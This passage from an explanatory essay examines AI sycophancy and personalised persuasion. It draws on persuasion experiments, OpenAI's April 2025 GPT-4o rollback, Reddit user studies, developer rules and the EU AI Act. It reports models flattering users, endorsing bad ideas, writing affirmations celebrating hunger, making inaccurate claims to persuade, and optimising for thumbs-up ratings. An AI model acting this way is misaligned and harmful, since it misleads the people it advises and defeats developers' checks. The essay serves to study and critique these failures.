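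The kind of conversation may also matter. Participants in Salvi's debates argued for an assigned side, so their messages may have revealed little about what they really thought. Hackenburg's participants discussed their own opinions for seven turns on average, so a model without their personal data could still learn about them and adapt as it went. This would make the benefit of having the data in advance look smaller. The two teams also measured persuasion differently, and there is no simple way to convert a change in odds into points on an opinion scale.

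Hackenburg's study is much larger and isolates personalisation better, so it gives the better estimate of what personal data adds to an ordinary political conversation. The models could adapt during the conversation in every condition, so the study doesn't test whether that has an effect. A small average could also hide larger effects on a few people, like those Williams and colleagues' models learned to target.

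### What persuaded people instead

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different instructions about how to persuade. Conversations moved opinions by 8.3 points under the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points under an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Instructions to appeal to the user's own moral values, or to draw out the user's views before arguing, were less persuasive than the basic one.

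The result for moral values is the most relevant to whether an AI should match the reasons it cites to its user. If arguing from a person's values were a particularly powerful way to change minds, this instruction should have helped. But the models had to infer those values and may have guessed badly, so an advisor that already knows a patient's priorities might do better.

When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since one model that the researchers told to make information up became less accurate but no more persuasive. People seem to have responded to the quantity of apparent evidence, which few of them could have checked during a nine-minute conversation.

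The researchers also had a second model score at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and send the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This made open-weight models (those that anyone can download) 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Klenk counts choosing replies only for their effect as manipulation. The second model judged each reply using the conversation so far. About half of the time it also had the participant's personal details, but these made little difference, so withholding personal data is a poor safeguard against this kind of manipulation.

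### How far the results apply to reasoning style

Few of these experiments changed one level of matching at a time. The table shows what each of the main ones varied.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Levels involved |
|---|---|---|
| Warm models | Training for a friendly tone | Wording, but conclusions changed too |
| Jain and colleagues, advice | Background on the user | Conclusion |
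| Jain and colleagues, politics | Background on the user | Mostly reasons and the choice of policy |
| Cheng and colleagues | Verdict and, separately, tone | Conclusion and reasons; wording |
| Salvi and colleagues | Personal details | Wording, form and reasons, with a fixed conclusion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Personal data and, separately, strategy | Wording, form and reasons, with a fixed conclusion |

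None of these experiments deliberately matched the system's decision process to the user's. None gave people the same conclusion argued from rules, similar cases or context, and then tested whether they were easier to persuade when the argument matched their own reasoning style. The results therefore apply to reasoning style only indirectly.

The persuasion experiments are somewhat reassuring. Hackenburg's models could adapt the form of their arguments to the user, yet knowing more about the user added less than a point to their persuasive effect. But the data described people's opinions and backgrounds, not how they reason. Political issues are also unusual in that most people have already heard arguments about them. Someone who has just received an unfamiliar test result may have no opinion to defend, and could be swayed much more by an explanation that feels like their own reasoning.

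The experiments on sycophancy are more worrying, because a system meant to adapt its explanation may also adapt its conclusion. A small change to Jain's experiment would test this for reasoning style. Instead of a memory profile, the model would receive one sentence saying the user prefers to reason from rules, or from similar cases. Other runs would include an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since even unrelated background made some models more agreeable. The researchers would describe each conflict from both sides. If the model adapts only its reasoning, its arguments should change with the user's preferred style, but it should blame the same person every time.

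## Deployed assistants and their developers' rules

A developer could run such an experiment before releasing a model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it had no release test for sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days because the model was flattering people and endorsing their bad ideas. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

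OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company had withdrawn the previous week's update and returned users to an earlier version. According to the post, the update was meant to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive, but OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

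Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest correction 0.3 points above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the correction wins by 0.14 points (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If that weight rises to 40% and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.02.

OpenAI says that, besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. In a case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. A test like this shows that the model could give a dangerous answer, but not how often it did.

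OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began withdrawing the whole update, not just the new reward signal, and restoring the earlier GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn.

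OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users like the model. Its accounts include no test results, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The accounts are still good evidence that an assistant can pass a company's tests and please its users while getting worse at advising them.

### An instruction to match the user

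Many people blamed the system prompt. On 29 April the programmer Simon Willison published a comparison of leaked copies of the prompt from before and after Sunday's change. In the older copy, OpenAI told the model that over a conversation "you adapt to the user's tone and preference", and to try to match the user's "vibe". In the newer copy, OpenAI removed these instructions and told the model to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery.

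*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, also includes a user who quotes the older instruction as proof that OpenAI built in the flattery on purpose. The researchers paraphrased every quotation to protect people's privacy, so the leaked copy is the better source for the instruction's wording.

The instruction combines two levels of matching in one phrase. Adapting to a user's tone affects the wording of an answer, but adapting to their "preference" could mean either using shorter paragraphs or telling them that their business plan is brilliant. The instruction doesn't specify which, and the new reward signal would have favoured the second reading whenever users liked the praise.

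But there is little evidence that the instruction caused the episode. OpenAI doesn't blame it in either of its accounts, both of which describe changes in training. OpenAI said that changing the prompt on Sunday removed much of the harm, which suggests that prompts matter, but an instruction against flattery could reduce flattery regardless of its cause.

### What users notice, and what some of them want

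Noshin and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with about 11 million members, for posts from July to December 2025. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments and read them for recurring themes. The posts were written after the rollback, so they mostly concern later versions of ChatGPT.

Some people recognised sycophancy by its opening praise, and others tested for it. One user gave ChatGPT bad startup ideas and found that it approved of them all. Some asked another company's model the same question, or asked it again from the opposite side. One noticed that a worried question about whether bananas cause allergies got a worrying answer, while a neutral question about their benefits and drawbacks got a balanced one. This comparison resembles the controlled experiments on sycophancy, but it involved only one person and one question, and there was nobody to check which answer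 was right.

People also worked around it by instructing ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, phrasing questions to hide the answer they hoped for, skipping the compliments, or moving to another assistant. Some stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

Others welcomed the agreement. One self-described mental health practitioner praised GPT-4o for telling people that asking for help had taken courage. Some users said ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adjust agreeableness to the context instead of trying to eliminate it.

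Part of this disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. When an assistant tells someone in distress that it took courage to ask for help, the remark is probably true and doesn't change the advice that follows. It isn't sycophantic under the stricter definition used by Li, Barry and colleagues. In another exchange, one user was worried by an article about a divorcing woman whom ChatGPT had only flattered and never challenged, and a second user replied that this seemed to be what she needed. That reply is harder to accept, because nobody in the discussion knew whether ChatGPT had told her anything she should have questioned.

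The posts can't show how common these views are. By the researchers' word counts, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. But their 73 search terms included ordinary words such as "letter" and "conversation", so some posts may have been unrelated to flattery. People who post on Reddit also tend to be younger, more Western and more interested in technology than other users.

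Self-selection is a more basic problem, because people who believe the flattery have no reason to complain. Those whom sycophancy misleads most are therefore the least likely to appear in the data. Memory is also unreliable. One user recalled that the April version of GPT-4o had been objective and that the versions after May were sycophantic, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account. The study is most useful as a list of behaviours and remedies for researchers to test.

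### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy before the April update. The February version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, told them not to flatter users or change the facts in an answer because of how someone phrased the question. OpenAI admitted in the same document that the models people were using did not yet fully follow the spec.

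OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company removed most of its detailed rules about style. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now depend more on each user's preferences.

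In January 2026, Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, which it uses to shape the model's character. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. But the two companies ask for similar things on adaptation.

| Level of matching | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
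|---|---|---|
| Wording | Largely follows the user's preferences | Claude may change its tone and style, but its values should stay the same |
| Form of explanation | Left to judgment, with the aim of helping people understand and choose for themselves | Left to judgment, including about preferences the user hasn't stated |
| Reasons cited | GPT may draw on what it knows about the user, and must answer truthfully if asked how it did so | Appeals to emotion or self-interest must be accurate and relevant |
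| Decision process | GPT should follow relevant professional norms, and may help users reflect but not decide for them | The reasoning Claude shows should be the reasoning behind its answer |
| Conclusion | GPT must be truthful about what it knows and how sure it is | Claude should give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome |

Anthropic distinguishes tone from substance more clearly. It compares Claude to an actor, who can play different parts and remain the same person. It also wants Claude to tell the truth diplomatically, but never to be dishonest for the sake of diplomacy. Under either document, an assistant could gently give the frightened patient the count of 1,000 people, but could not tell her that she was almost certainly fine and needed no further test.

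The constitution also includes a version of the publicity test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Under this test, Claude could use the argument about the patient's family only if it also told her that the recommendation came from a guideline.

Neither company asks its model to reason as each user does. OpenAI's reference to professional norms is closer to the view that an AI should reason as the relevant experts do. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For matching, the difficult cases are mostly in the middle of the table. Deciding which of several true reasons a model should give to whom is much harder than saying that it should speak plainly and not lie.

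### Autonomy and contested questions

The revised Spec addresses a question from the philosophical arguments: whether an AI should follow the standards a user has now or those they would hold after reflection. OpenAI wants GPT to consider how a user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had time to think. For example, it could point out to an angry user that they may regret sending an email. But it must not treat its prediction of what a user would decide as a decision they have already made.

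An assistant that notices a hiring manager's preference for elite universities may show her the pattern, but may not correct for it without telling her because it assumes she would want this. The limit is sensible because the manager can check a pattern she is shown, but wouldn't know to check a hidden correction. The assistant still has some influence, because it chooses which consequences to mention.

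OpenAI justifies this deference partly by arguing, in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to lean towards autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person asking about it.

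The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing it cares about them having other people to turn to. This would suit many of the Reddit users who valued ChatGPT's kindness, and it doesn't require Claude to agree with them.

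On politically contested questions, Anthropic asks Claude to present the main views fairly, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions to itself, but also to state plainly what the evidence clearly shows. OpenAI's 2025 rules were similar. Google, whose public guidance for its Gemini app is much shorter, asks Gemini to follow users' directions, to adapt to their needs and, by default, to offer several points of view on contested subjects.

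These rules work best on one answer at a time. A model that mirrors a student's politics, as some did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, could follow these rules in every explanation. A developer would have to compare answers across many users to notice the slant.

### Rules and behaviour

A published rule shows what a company wants, or what it wants people to think it wants. Users can hold the company to it, but it isn't evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o about ten weeks after publishing its rule against sycophancy.

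OpenAI has since tested how well its models follow the Spec, and its alignment blog reported overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The scores mostly rose, but they come from the company's own tests and predate the October 2026 revision. They are also averages over the whole document, so if questions about sycophancy made up 5% of the test, a model could fail all of them and still score 95%.

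### Memory and personality settings

After the rollback, OpenAI promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Users could already write custom instructions, and in August 2025 OpenAI added a choice of personalities, including a sarcastic one and a supportive one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all draw on earlier conversations. Users can turn this off, delete what the assistant has stored, or start a temporary conversation that doesn't use memory.

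These settings don't correspond neatly to the levels of matching. A user who picks a supportive personality is asking for a different tone, but research on models trained to be warm suggests that the conclusions may change too. Jain and colleagues found that stored profiles can make a model more sycophantic, so people who leave memory on have reason to want to know how it affects the answers. Switching memory off removes whatever was making the model agreeable, but it also removes useful facts, such as that the user is a nurse.

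The revised Spec has a new section on personalisation. KIberblick reports that GPT should not use a stored detail merely because it is available, or turn a single request into a permanent preference. It should distinguish what the user told it from what it inferred, and the user's explicit instructions override anything it inferred from past conversations. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. If they ask how GPT used their information, it should answer fully and correctly.

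That last requirement depends on the user thinking to ask. Noshin and colleagues cite a proposal by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang that an AI should disclose, without being asked, when it has adapted to someone's preferences. An assistant could do this by listing, under each answer, the stored details that shaped it. For example, the patient who asks about a biopsy might see "You are a nurse" and "You dislike medical procedures". She could then tell the assistant to ignore the second one and see if the advice changes.

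Such a list could easily be wrong. The software can record which details it gave the model, but a model can receive a detail without using it. Asking the model is no better, since models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. A more reliable method is to run the question several times with each detail and several times without it, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If the model recommended the biopsy in 18 of 20 answers when it wasn't given the patient's dislike of procedures, and in 9 of 20 when it was, that detail probably affected the recommendation. Running 40 answers for every question would be expensive, but a developer could do it for a sample of medical and financial questions and publish which kinds of stored detail tend to change the advice.

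### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

European law also limits how far a company may let an assistant go. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
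2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only when the system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm.

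The effect on people is enough to meet Article 5's second condition, even if nobody intended it, so the article avoids the philosophical dispute over whether manipulation requires intent. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system could learn manipulative techniques from training on human feedback without its developer intending this. The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its methods and leaves people able to decide for themselves.

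The harm requirement makes the ban much narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation. Suppose an assistant hides a biopsy's bleeding risk from a patient so that she will book the procedure. This is deceptive, it stops her making an informed decision, and she might otherwise have refused. Whether it breaks Article 5 could still depend on how likely serious bleeding is. On Klenk's view, the assistant would have manipulated her even if the biopsy had caused no complications.

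Most flattery would fall outside the ban for the same reason. Praising a weak poem doesn't cause significant harm, but encouraging someone with an eating disorder to go hungry could. A regulator might investigate that under either ban, but would still have to show that the system's technique had distorted the person's behaviour. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, which fits the worry about an assistant that slowly confirms a user's suspicions of other people. To prove such harm, a regulator would probably need months of that person's conversations and some way of showing what they would have done without the assistant.
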